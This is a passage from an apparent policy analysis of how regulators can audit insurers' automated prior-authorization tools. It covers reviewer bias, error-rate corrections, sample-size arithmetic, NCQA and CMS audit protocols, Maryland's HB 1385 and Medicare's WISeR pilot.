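Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly after learning that it ended badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, measured it with 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only the outcome, making temporary injuries permanent and permanent ones temporary.

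The researchers divided the cases at random into two sets and sent them to 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study. The anaesthetists rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

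The care was the same in both versions, so only the outcome could have changed the ratings. The study is 35 years old and covers one specialty, and its reviewers relied on their personal sense of good practice. Reviewers applying a written rule might be less influenced by the outcome. But an insurer's file often continues past the denial and may record an emergency admission or a full recovery. In the MRI example, a reader who learns that the patient's leg became permanently weak will probably look harder for the sentence in the scanned letter than one who learns that the leg recovered.

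### When the reader can see the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the tool's decision may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own reading of the evidence would not support it. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Two older studies of American public agencies found people resisting a machine's advice, with very different results.

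*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

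The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen incorrect scores. Most were close to the correct value, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and checked what staff had done up to December 2017. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others, apparently because they had noticed danger that the displayed score did not reflect. Among the families they visited in that range, investigators then opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

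Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those given the label by mistake. Below the highest scores, an inflated score made little visible difference to how often staff investigated. Investigating a mislabelled case was not always an error, because a family with a lower score could still need a visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it important that staff could hear the allegation and open the original records, where the missing information was still correct. The staff had also learned to screen calls before the tool arrived, and the researchers did not know whether later recruits would do as well. An auditor can also give readers the original documents. Readers who receive only the tool's summary cannot notice what it left out.

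Bail judges did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases.

Checking whether the judges were right is difficult, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss court. The court assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the researchers compared stricter and more lenient judges to estimate how many defendants below each risk score would have misbehaved if all of them had been released. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they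 compared the result with that of releasing the 80% with the lowest scores.

On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made better use of facts it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money than the other judges did. They had about as many years of experience as the others, so an auditor could not have picked them out by seniority.

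The two studies probably reached different results largely because the tasks differed. The hotline staff could spot a faulty score by reading records that contradicted it. The judges usually had no error to correct, and had to predict the future better than a formula based on many past cases. A physician who checks whether an insurer's tool overlooked a letter is doing something closer to the hotline staff's task. Questioning the tool's forecast of how long a patient will need rehabilitation is more like the judges' task, and a medical licence is weaker evidence that the physician will be right about that.

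People may also follow a recommendation without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. A judge may have to answer for releasing someone against advice, but can point to the advice after following it. An audit reader who has to justify every disagreement with the tool would have a similar incentive to agree.

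### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

The hotline and bail tools displayed scores and short recommendations. Newer experiments use chatbots, which can also give arguments for their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received some suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors.

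About 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions, and despite their training, those who received flawed ones had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. The comparison group received correct suggestions, so the difference in scores combines the harm from flawed suggestions with the lost benefit of correct ones. Separating these effects would require a group that received no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had a no-advice baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy below it.

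Experienced reviewers are better at recognising wrong suggestions, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

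A trial in cardiology was more encouraging. General cardiologists assessed complex cases with help from AMIE, a medical language model, and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that the cardiologists identified most of the fabrications and that cardiologist and model together made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any fabrications they missed.

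The clinicians in these tests were making diagnoses, not auditing an insurer. Auditors are told to look for mistakes and may have more time, both of which should help. But a qualified reader may miss a wrong answer even when the evidence against it is in the file.

### How reader error changes an audit's result

Even a fairly good reviewer can produce a very misleading error rate if wrongful denials are rare. A reviewer's accuracy consists of sensitivity, the share of wrongful denials they catch, and specificity, the share of correct denials they accept.

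If 2% of 10,000 denials are wrong, reviewers with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would catch 160 of the 200 wrong denials. They would also wrongly flag 490 of the 9,800 correct ones. The audit would therefore flag 650 files and report an error rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. Only about a quarter of the flagged files would be real errors.

The same readers would make two tools look more alike than they are. If a second tool wrongly denied 4% of its cases, twice the rate of the first, the audit would report 8%. That is less than a quarter higher than the rate it would report for the first tool.

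An auditor who knows the readers' accuracy can undo the distortion. The reported rate is made up of the wrong denials that readers catch and the correct ones that they fault:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 ÷ 0.75, or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests and call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards et al, 2026) reviews the method.

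Small errors in the assumed specificity change the corrected rate a lot. If the true specificity is 95% but the auditor assumes 96%, the corrected rate is 3.3%. Assuming 94% gives 0.7%, and assuming 93% gives a negative rate, which is impossible. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter far less here. Assuming 70% or 90% instead of 80% gives 2.3% or 1.8%.

The distortion is smaller when errors are common. If readers with the same accuracy had produced the Medicare review's estimate of 13.3% for prior authorization, the corrected rate would be about 11%. Because that review made it harder to fault a denial than to clear one, its readers may well have had higher specificity and lower sensitivity. With a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 70%, the corrected rate would be about 18%.

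The formula also corrects only the total, so the auditor still doesn't know which 160 of the 650 flagged files are the real errors. If readers could override the tool, as Maryland's HB 1385 proposed, they would reverse 490 correct denials along with the 160 wrong ones.

### Explicit criteria and second readers

Written criteria are the easiest way to make reviewers more consistent. When reviewing the denial of an MRI scan, they can use a form to record whether any document mentions a sign of nerve damage, and on which page, instead of judging whether the denial was reasonable. A colleague can then check the answer in a minute. But reviewers who follow the same form will also share its omissions. If the form lists three signs of nerve damage and the patient has a fourth, every reviewer may agree on the wrong answer.

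A better rating scale does not seem to make reviews more reliable. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* compared a scale with a few fixed categories and a continuous one, and found no clear gain in precision from the continuous scale. Because reliability was low on both, it recommended working out in advance how many independent reviews each case needs.

With two readers, much depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. This table uses the same 2% error rate and the same reader accuracy as before, and assumes that the readers make their mistakes independently:

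| Who must call the denial wrong | Wrong denials caught | Correct denials faulted | Reported error rate | Flagged files that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reader | 80% | 5% | 6.5% | 25% |
| Either of two readers | 96% | 9.8% | 11.5% | 17% |
| Both of two readers | 64% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 84% |
| Two readers, with a third to settle disagreements | 90% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 72% |

The third reader, or adjudicator, brings the reported rate close to the truth and would have to read only about 10% of the files. The English hospital study used a less demanding version, in which only suspected cases went to an expert for discussion. These discussions could therefore remove false alarms but could not recover errors that the first reader had missed.

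The weak point in the table is its assumption that reviewers judge independently. Two reviewers who trained together, or who both see the tool's answer, will tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion adds little. *Unexpected death within 72 hours of emergency department visit* reports very strong agreement between two experts who did not see each other's verdicts, but acknowledges that both knew the patients had died and could have been biased in the same direction.

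High agreement between readers is therefore ambiguous. Two independent readers with the accuracy in the table would have a kappa of only 0.18, because most of their flags are false alarms, which fall on different files for each reader. A kappa of 0.8 in an audit with so few errors could mean that its readers are far more accurate than these or that they share a bias.

### Blinding the reader

The obvious remedy for hindsight bias is to hide the outcome from reviewers. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US government, recommends this for reviews of diagnostic mistakes, along with having an independent panel carry out a structured assessment of the care. For a coverage decision, the auditor would remove everything dated after the denial. This also keeps reviewers from faulting a tool for ignoring documents that had not yet arrived.

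Hiding the tool's answer is harder. The auditor has to remove the denial letter and the staff's notes from the file, and if the sample contains only denials, the reader knows the answer anyway. The auditor can mix in approved requests, which also tests for wrongful approvals. HB 1385 required none of this and seems to be written on the assumption that the reader sees the tool's answer.

A reviewer who has to see the tool's answer should at least record their own verdict first. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians when shown first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI compared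 their assessments, so the procedure is workable at least in an experiment.

It is worth showing readers the tool's answer later, because the tool may have found a page they overlooked, and seeing its answer gives them a chance to correct the mistake. If the auditor records each reader's verdict before and after, the number of readers who changed their minds, and in which direction, gives some indication of how strongly the tool influences them.

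### Test cases with known answers

To find the readers' sensitivity and specificity, which none of these measures gives, the auditor can add test cases to the sample without telling the readers which files they are. Test cases are files whose right answer a panel has already settled.

A good way to write the test files is to adapt the method of Caplan and colleagues. The auditor takes a real request and makes a copy that differs in one decisive fact. For example, one version of the doctor's letter mentions the patient's weak leg and the other does not, so denying the scan is wrong in the first case and right in the second. A reviewer who accepts both denials has probably missed the letter. In the second, unblinded stage, the auditor can also measure automation bias directly by attaching a wrong recommendation from the tool to some of the files.

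The panel can only settle test cases that have a clear answer, so readers will probably do better on them than on the borderline requests in any real sample. Measuring specificity precisely enough for the correction also requires many test cases. If readers wrongly fault five of 100 correct denials, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from roughly 2% to 11%. For an audit that reported an error rate of 6.5%, the corrected rate could be anything from zero to almost 6%.

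A smaller set of test files can still help show when reviewers' standards change. In the English hospital study, the later reviewers may have found fewer avoidable deaths because care had improved or because their standards had shifted. If both groups had read the same few dozen test files, a marked shift in standards would probably have shown up as a difference in their judgements of those files.

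## How many files must be read?

Maryland's HB 1385 set no minimum number of files. The number an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. A few dozen files will usually expose a common error, but measuring how often it happens takes hundreds, and comparing two groups of patients can take more than a thousand. These figures assume that the auditor draws files at random from a long list and that readers judge every file correctly.

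### Finding at least one wrong denial

If a share p of denials is wrong, a randomly chosen file has a 1 − p chance of being a correct denial. The chance that n files are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, and in every other case the auditor finds at least one error:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

HHS OIG's 2022 review estimated that about 13% of prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage were wrong. At that rate, eight files would all be correct 33% of the time (0.87⁸), so they would reveal an error 67% of the time. The same formula gives the other chances in this table:

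| Files read | 13% of denials wrong | 5% wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 67% | 34% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 98% | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

An auditor who reads 30 files will almost certainly find a fault as common as the one in Medicare, but will usually miss one that affects 1% of denials. The 15 insurers in that review issued about 12,000 prior authorization denials in a single week, so an error rate of just 0.1% would mean 12 people wrongly denied a week, or more than 600 a year. An auditor who read 300 files would probably not find any of them.

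Repeated audits are more likely to find rare errors. If the tool stays the same, someone who reads 30 new files every quarter has a 70% chance of seeing an error that affects 1% of files within a year.

An insurer whose 30 sampled denials were all correct may be tempted to claim that its tool makes no mistakes. The rule of three gives a quick check on such claims: after n files without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. To derive it, look for the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

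(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. Thirty clean files are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 10%, and 300 clean files with up to 1%. The rule overstates the limit for very small samples. For eight files it gives 38%, while the exact limit is 31%.

### Measuring the error rate

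A regulator who has found a wrong denial will want to know how common such denials are. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 250 files and an error rate of 13%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 250), or about 4 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 9% to 17%. With 30 files, the margin is 12 points and the range is 1% to 25%, which is too wide to be much help in deciding whether to intervene. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many files. A margin of 2 points takes about 1,090 files.

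These figures are for the simplest kind of sample. The 2022 Medicare review got a wider range from about as many files, partly because it had to weight them unequally.

### Comparing two groups of patients

Suppose 10% of the denials issued to one group of patients are wrong, and 15% of those issued to another. To detect the gap, an auditor needs this many files from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

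The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, so if the groups really had the same error rate, the audit would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the audit would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. The result is about 680 files per group, or 1,360 in all. With 30 files per group, the audit would detect the gap less than one time in ten.

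The auditor must read even more files if one group is small and the sample is drawn from a single list. When one denial in ten belongs to the group with the 15% error rate, a simple random sample needs about 4,300 files for the same power, because most of them come from the larger group. Drawing equal numbers from each group avoids this increase, but the auditor must know each person's group before choosing the files.

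Denial rates are far easier to compare, since the insurer's database already holds every decision. With 15,000 requests from each group, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between denial rates of 10% and 11% without opening a file. The comparison would not show which denials were wrong. But reading files is a slow and insensitive way to detect that a tool treats two groups differently, or that two versions of the software behave differently.

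### NCQA's eight files

The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits American health insurers, bases its ratings on far fewer files. *An Explanation of the “8 and 30” File Sampling Procedure* (Valente, 2001) describes the method. Surveyors obtain 30 files and 10 spares, and read eight. If all eight pass a check, they stop and rate the insurer "high". If any fails, they read 22 more and rate the insurer by the share of the 30 that pass: high for at least 90%, medium for 60% to 89%, and low for anything less.

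The method dates from 1996, but in June 2026 NCQA's *Latest News*, a page of policy changes, still linked to Valente's explanation of it. Some details have changed. According to NCQA's *2022 UM CR PN Policy Updates* (2022), the insurer submits a full list of its files and NCQA randomly selects 40. NCQA also reviews at least 75 files per product line when a health plan seeks accreditation for utilization review, though that total probably covers several samples.

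Eight files are enough to catch a very poor performer. If only 60% of an insurer's files would pass, the chance that all eight pass is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. Valente calls the estimate "just precise enough" for this purpose and acknowledges that a medium performer may get a high rating.

Insurers in the medium band would often be rated high. For example, an insurer with 13% of its files failing a check has a 33% chance of a high rating after eight files. If any of those eight fails, the insurer can still earn a high rating as long as no more than three of the 30 fail. Overall, it would be rated high about 55% of the time.

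Some insurers also complained that 30 files is a much larger share of a small company's denials than of a large company's. Valente was right to reject this objection on statistical grounds. A random sample of 30 gives about as accurate an estimate for 10,000 denials as for 1,000, and the estimate is more accurate when a company has barely more than 30 denials.

Valente also warned against using one sample of 30 to judge several kinds of decision, since each kind needs its own sample. If an automated tool handles a tenth of an insurer's denials, 30 randomly chosen denial files will include about three of its cases, and the surveyors' rating will mostly reflect denials the tool didn't handle.

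But the greater limitation is what surveyors look for. Valente's examples for denials are whether the insurer decided in time and whether a qualified professional made the decision. NCQA's *UM Accreditation 2025 Proposed Updates* similarly describes a random sample of up to 40 denials, which surveyors read for evidence of timely notification. In the earlier MRI example, the hurried clinician who overlooked the patient's weak leg would meet both the timing and qualification requirements.

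### Medicare's thirty denials

CMS checks more of the substance when it audits Medicare Advantage insurers. Under the version of its *Part C Organization Determinations, Appeals, and Grievances (ODAG) Program Audit Protocol* filed in 2023, auditors select 30 denials from the insurer's lists of care requests, appeals and payment claims. They also read 10 requests that the insurer dismissed and 20 complaints to check whether it classified them properly.

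One of the protocol's seven standards for handling coverage requests is "clinical accuracy", and the other six are procedural. Auditors check, for example, that the patient received a proper notice, that someone with enough medical expertise reviewed the case, and that the insurer had a good reason for extending a deadline. They also check whether the insurer met its deadlines in every case on the lists, which requires only dates and is in effect an aggregate audit. CMS's *Supporting Statement Part A* describes timeliness as the focus of these reviews.

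The protocol has auditors select denials to cover a variety of services, such as emergency care and hospital stays, rather than at random, and for complaints they target cases that look misclassified. The share of errors among the 30 denials therefore can't be projected to all the insurer's denials, and the sample would be too small for a useful estimate even if it were random. A small sample can still expose a common fault, and CMS may then require the insurer to explain the cause and work out how many other people it affected.

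Under CMS's revised rules for 2027 audits, auditors will select up to 40 denials, according to the agency's *Responses to Comments Received*. CMS had proposed a minimum number, but insurers objected that they could not predict the work, so it set a maximum instead and kept the option of adding files to investigate a specific issue. Auditors will also check whether insurers' own coverage criteria comply with Medicare's rules, since noncompliance was a frequent problem in the 2022 review.

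Ten more files raise the chance of catching an error that affects 1% of files only from 26% to 33%. CMS also expects the larger sample to cover more, including decisions made while patients are receiving care and the work of the many contractors that process requests. An auditor might still see only a few files from any one contractor.

Medicare uses larger samples when it checks its own payments. It pays insurers more for sicker members, and separate audits test whether medical records support the diagnoses behind those payments. CMS's *Update Status MA RADV Audits* (2026) gives sample sizes of 35 to 200 members per contract, depending on factors such as the contract's size. With a random sample of 200 denials, the margin of error around a 13% error rate would be just under 5 percentage points.

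### What belongs on the list of cases

Even a large random sample reveals nothing about cases missing from the list it was drawn from. NCQA's *UM Accreditation 2026*, a set of proposed standards, limits this part of the file review to denials based on medical necessity. CMS's lists include approvals, but the 30 files its auditors read for clinical accuracy are all denials. Auditors therefore can't find wrongful approvals in either sample.

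Automatic approvals are especially easy to leave out. If an insurer compiles its list from the cases its clinicians handled, every request that the software approved on its own will be missing.

CMS leaves withdrawn requests off its lists of care requests, and the 2027 revision keeps that exclusion. Some withdrawals are innocent, such as when a patient changes doctors. But an insurer's staff might call a clinic to say that the tool has marked a request for a scan as failing the criteria, and the clinic might withdraw the request to save time. The patient would then go without the scan, and auditors would have no denial to sample. An insurer that encouraged such withdrawals could lower both its denial rate and the number of errors in its sample.

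How an insurer labels a refusal can have the same effect. Under NCQA's proposed standards, refusing physiotherapy because the patient has used up a fixed number of visits does not require a review of medical necessity. If a tool miscounted the visits, its wrongful refusals would not appear on the list of medical necessity denials.

Auditors of a tool also need the list to show which cases the tool handled. The list of care requests in the 2023 protocol has 25 columns, including the contractor that processed the request and the reason for any denial, but no column records whether software was used. An auditor could not draw a sample of one tool's decisions from this list.

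CMS auditors test the lists by picking 10 cases from each one and comparing them with the insurer's own systems. If a tenth of the entries were wrong, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one error. This test can't find cases that the insurer left out, because the sample comes from the list itself. To find omissions, an auditor has to start from another source, such as doctors' records of the requests they sent, and check whether each one appears on the list.

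### Errors that come in clusters

A single software fault can produce many errors at once. CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* describes several such faults. At one insurer, weekend processing of eligibility files temporarily cut off people's active coverage. Elsewhere, system edits made approvals unavailable for part of the year they should have covered. CMS notes that insurers' system problems often affect many members before anyone detects them.

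Clustering does not change the formulas as long as the auditor draws each file at random from the complete list. If a tool ignores scanned letters and this makes 1% of denials wrong, each file drawn still has a 1% chance of containing the error, even if all the letters came from two clinics.

It does matter if the auditor draws the files in batches. Taking 10 files from each of 25 randomly chosen clinics is convenient, but files from the same clinic tend to be right or wrong together, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

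design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of files per clinic, and ρ measures how similar files from the same clinic are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 250 files therefore give only as much precision as about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error around a 13% error rate grows from 4 percentage points to nearly 6.

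Sampling by date can also distort the result. Until 2001, NCQA's surveyors chose a random date and took the first file in alphabetical order from that day. A file from a day with few denials therefore had a better chance of selection than one from a day with many, and on days with many denials, patients whose surnames came late in the alphabet had little chance. Selecting from the full list, as NCQA now does, removes both problems.

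### After an update

A sample of case files covers only the software that was running when the insurer decided those cases. Under the 2023 protocol, an insurer with at least 500,000 members has to list only two weeks of care requests, ending on the date of the audit letter. Insurers with fewer than 50,000 members list 12 weeks. If an insurer installs a new version of the software after the date of the letter, none of the sampled files will have passed through it.

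CMS's 2025 report describes a prior authorization system that processed appeals incorrectly because its logic for handling duplicate requests failed after updates. A sample from the week before the updates could have contained no errors. If an update falls in the middle of the audit period and the 30 files divide evenly, each version has 15, and finding no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 20% in either version.

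Delay adds to the problem, because an insurer's software can change before the findings are published. HHS OIG's 2022 findings concerned decisions from 2019, and the insurers have probably changed much of their software since. CMS plans to replace some of its audit lists with data that insurers report quarterly, though not before 2028. CMS concedes that these data may be less recent than the lists it collects now, but it wants to spare insurers from reporting everything twice.

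An auditor can partly solve the problem by having insurers record the software version for every decision and drawing a new sample after each major update. An auditor with access to the old and new versions can also run both on the same past requests and read only the files on which they disagree. If the versions differ on 100 of 5,000 requests, reading those 100 files is enough to tell whether the new version handles the 5,000 better, but not how clinicians will respond to its recommendations.

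## What does case-file review cost, and who should do it?

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services expected that, under HB 1385, the state's Insurance Administration would hire one utilization review coordinator, a licensed health care professional, to audit insurers' tools and read patients' records. It estimated that this would cost $99,736 in the first budget year, about $118,200 in the second, and $134,800 a year by 2031. The first-year figure is lower because the bill would have taken effect three months into the budget year.

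### What one coordinator can read

The estimate does not say how many files the coordinator would read. Suppose she has 1,600 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings. At $118,200 a year, each hour costs about $74, and the cost of a file depends on how long it takes:

| Time per file | Files a year | Cost per file | Cost of 250 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3,200 | $37 | $9,200 |
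| 1 hour | 1,600 | $74 | $18,500 |
| 2 hours | 800 | $148 | $36,900 |

A random sample of 250 files is enough to measure an error rate of 13% to within about 4 percentage points, and one coordinator could review a sample of that size for between 3 and 12 tools a year. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes she spends all her time reading files. Someone also has to draw the samples, chase missing records and write up the findings. If that took half her time, she would read half as many files and each would cost twice as much.

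The reading times are assumptions. Finding the dates of six weeks of physiotherapy might take ten minutes, while a file on a long hospital stay could take an afternoon. Timing the first 50 files of an audit would give a better estimate. Having a second reader review every file would roughly double the cost, but having them review only the files the first reader flags would add little.

No regulator could read every case file. In a Medicare pilot described below, two companies alone denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Maryland's coordinator would need 6 to 25 years to read those files. But the sample she needs to read hardly grows with the number of denials, so her time mainly limits how many tools she can audit separately.

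### Costs outside the state budget

A fiscal note estimates a bill's effect on public budgets for legislators, so this one covers the regulator's costs but not the insurers'. Under subsection (e), insurers would have had to find the records and explain what their tools had recommended. Under subsection (f), they would also have had to pay someone to evaluate patients' health outcomes every quarter. They would probably have passed some of these costs on in premiums.

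The note also leaves out the cost of errors that nobody finds. If 13% of denials are wrong, as in the 2022 Medicare review, and the reader makes no mistakes, finding each wrongful denial costs between $280 and $1,140. If 1% are wrong, it costs between $3,700 and $14,800. All of these amounts are more than the price of a $112 walker, but less than the $24,000 that Medicare pays on average for a stay in inpatient rehabilitation.

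The price of the care is a poor measure of the harm, though. A patient who goes without a walker may fall. Delays also burden patients, even those who eventually get the care. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who used to drive five hours round trip for each spinal injection. After Medicare began to require approval, he had to make the trip twice for one injection, and neither the state nor the insurer pays for those hours.

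The cost per error also leaves out errors in other files that reviewing one file can help find. In the Medicare review, a $108 claim led an insurer to a fault that might have affected 163 other claims. Two hours of the Maryland coordinator's time would cost more than $108, but would be cheap if someone then corrected all the other claims.

### Same specialty as whom?

The estimate covers one licensed professional, but the bill's sponsor and the state medical society both wanted reviewers with more specific expertise. Hill wanted the reviewer to share the treating provider's specialty. In a letter to the Maryland General Assembly, MedChi asked for a physician who was board-certified, or eligible for certification, in the same specialty as the treatment, and who knew the treatment from clinical experience. MedChi noted that Maryland's prior authorization law already uses similar language.

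These amendments could send the same file to different reviewers. If a family doctor orders an MRI scan of the back, Hill's version would require another family doctor to review the file. MedChi's version might require a radiologist, who performs the service, or a spine specialist, who treats the condition. MedChi's version also allows only physicians to review files, so it would have excluded dentists and psychologists even in their own fields. Associations of both professions also supported the bill, according to the Maryland General Assembly's witness list.

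A specialist is most useful when a file requires clinical judgment, such as whether a weak leg is a sign of nerve damage, but many files don't. In the 2022 Medicare review, a coding expert settled 268 of the 430 files without a physician. If a specialist costs $200 an hour and every file takes an hour, having specialists read 250 files would cost $50,000. If the coordinator read them all first and passed on the same share as in the Medicare review, the specialists would read 94, and the total cost, including the coordinator's time, would be about $37,300.

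Specialists may also have a financial interest in the treatments they review. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lists keyhole surgery for arthritic knees among services that may be wasteful, and gives an orthopaedic surgeon as an example of a suitable reviewer. The surgeon is best qualified to judge whether a particular patient needs the operation, but may also earn a living from performing it.

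Neither Hill nor MedChi offered evidence that specialists judge coverage more accurately than other clinicians. An auditor could test this cheaply by giving the same files with known answers to nurses, general physicians and specialists. Without such a test, it makes more sense to require expertise suited to the question in each file than the same specialty every time.

### TechNet's objections

TechNet (2026) accepted file review in audits but fairly objected that the bill did not specify who had to provide the licensed reader: the insurer, the pharmacy benefits manager, the review agent or the software vendor. The budget analysts assumed that the state would hire the reader, which fits a requirement for the Commissioner's own audits. TechNet wanted the company using the tool to provide the reader. That would have settled the question, but it would also have let the company under audit choose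 and pay the person judging its decisions.

TechNet's objection to quarterly outcome reviews is stronger. Subsection (f) treated a tool that marks cancer treatments for refusal like one that rarely affects anyone's care. If an insurer with ten tools met the requirement by reading 30 files per tool each quarter, that would be 1,200 files a year. At an hour each, they would occupy the Maryland coordinator for nine months. Three months may also be too short to see what happened to the patients. It would be better to review the riskiest tools often and thoroughly, and the others less often.

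But it matters who decides which tools are risky. TechNet complained that the bill made no exception for "well-validated" tools, but a tool can do well in validation by repeating the insurer's old mistakes. It would be better to base the tiers on how many requests a tool marks for refusal and how much harm results if it is wrong. TechNet's proposed "reasonable effort" standard is too vague for an insurer to know how much review is enough.

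TechNet's worry about proprietary data is reasonable, and the law could require inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential. But the 2025 law already allowed inspections of tools, so defeating HB 1385 did not remove that power. TechNet's proposal to limit inspections to outputs and performance metrics would be too narrow for a case-file review. The reviewer needs to know what information the tool had, which criteria it applied and what it recommended, but doesn't need the model's code.

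TechNet wanted to require only companies that develop and control a tool to improve it. An insurer using someone else's software would just have to notify the vendor. An insurer may be unable to rewrite a vendor's program, but it can change the settings, send more cases to staff or stop using the tool. Maryland's law regulates insurers and their review agents, so if a vendor falls outside it, TechNet's amendment could leave nobody with a legal duty to fix a fault in the tool.

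### A Medicare pilot that pays for refusals

Medicare is testing an arrangement that gives reviewers a direct financial interest in their decisions. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, seldom required prior authorization before 2026. In January 2026, CMS started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. In each state, a private company uses AI to help review authorization requests. If a doctor provides the care without requesting authorization first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

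The WISeR companies do utilization review, not auditing, but the way they are paid shows why a reader's independence matters. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, Medicare pays its ordinary regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, but pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they avert. The regional contractor then pays or denies a claim according to the company's decision, so it does not provide a second opinion.

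CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the elements of the payment for refusing a request:

payment = average regional cost of the service × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

The discount allows for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. EFF says companies can receive up to 20% of the savings, while *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, gives 25%. At a 20% rate and a 3% discount, a company earns $194 for refusing a $1,000 service and nothing for approving it. The newsletter quotes a warning from CMS's actuary that this arrangement gives companies "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

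Refusing an expensive service can be worth thousands of dollars. The average skin substitute service cost $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Refusing one would earn about $4,100 on the same assumptions, though CMS adjusts the calculation to current prices.
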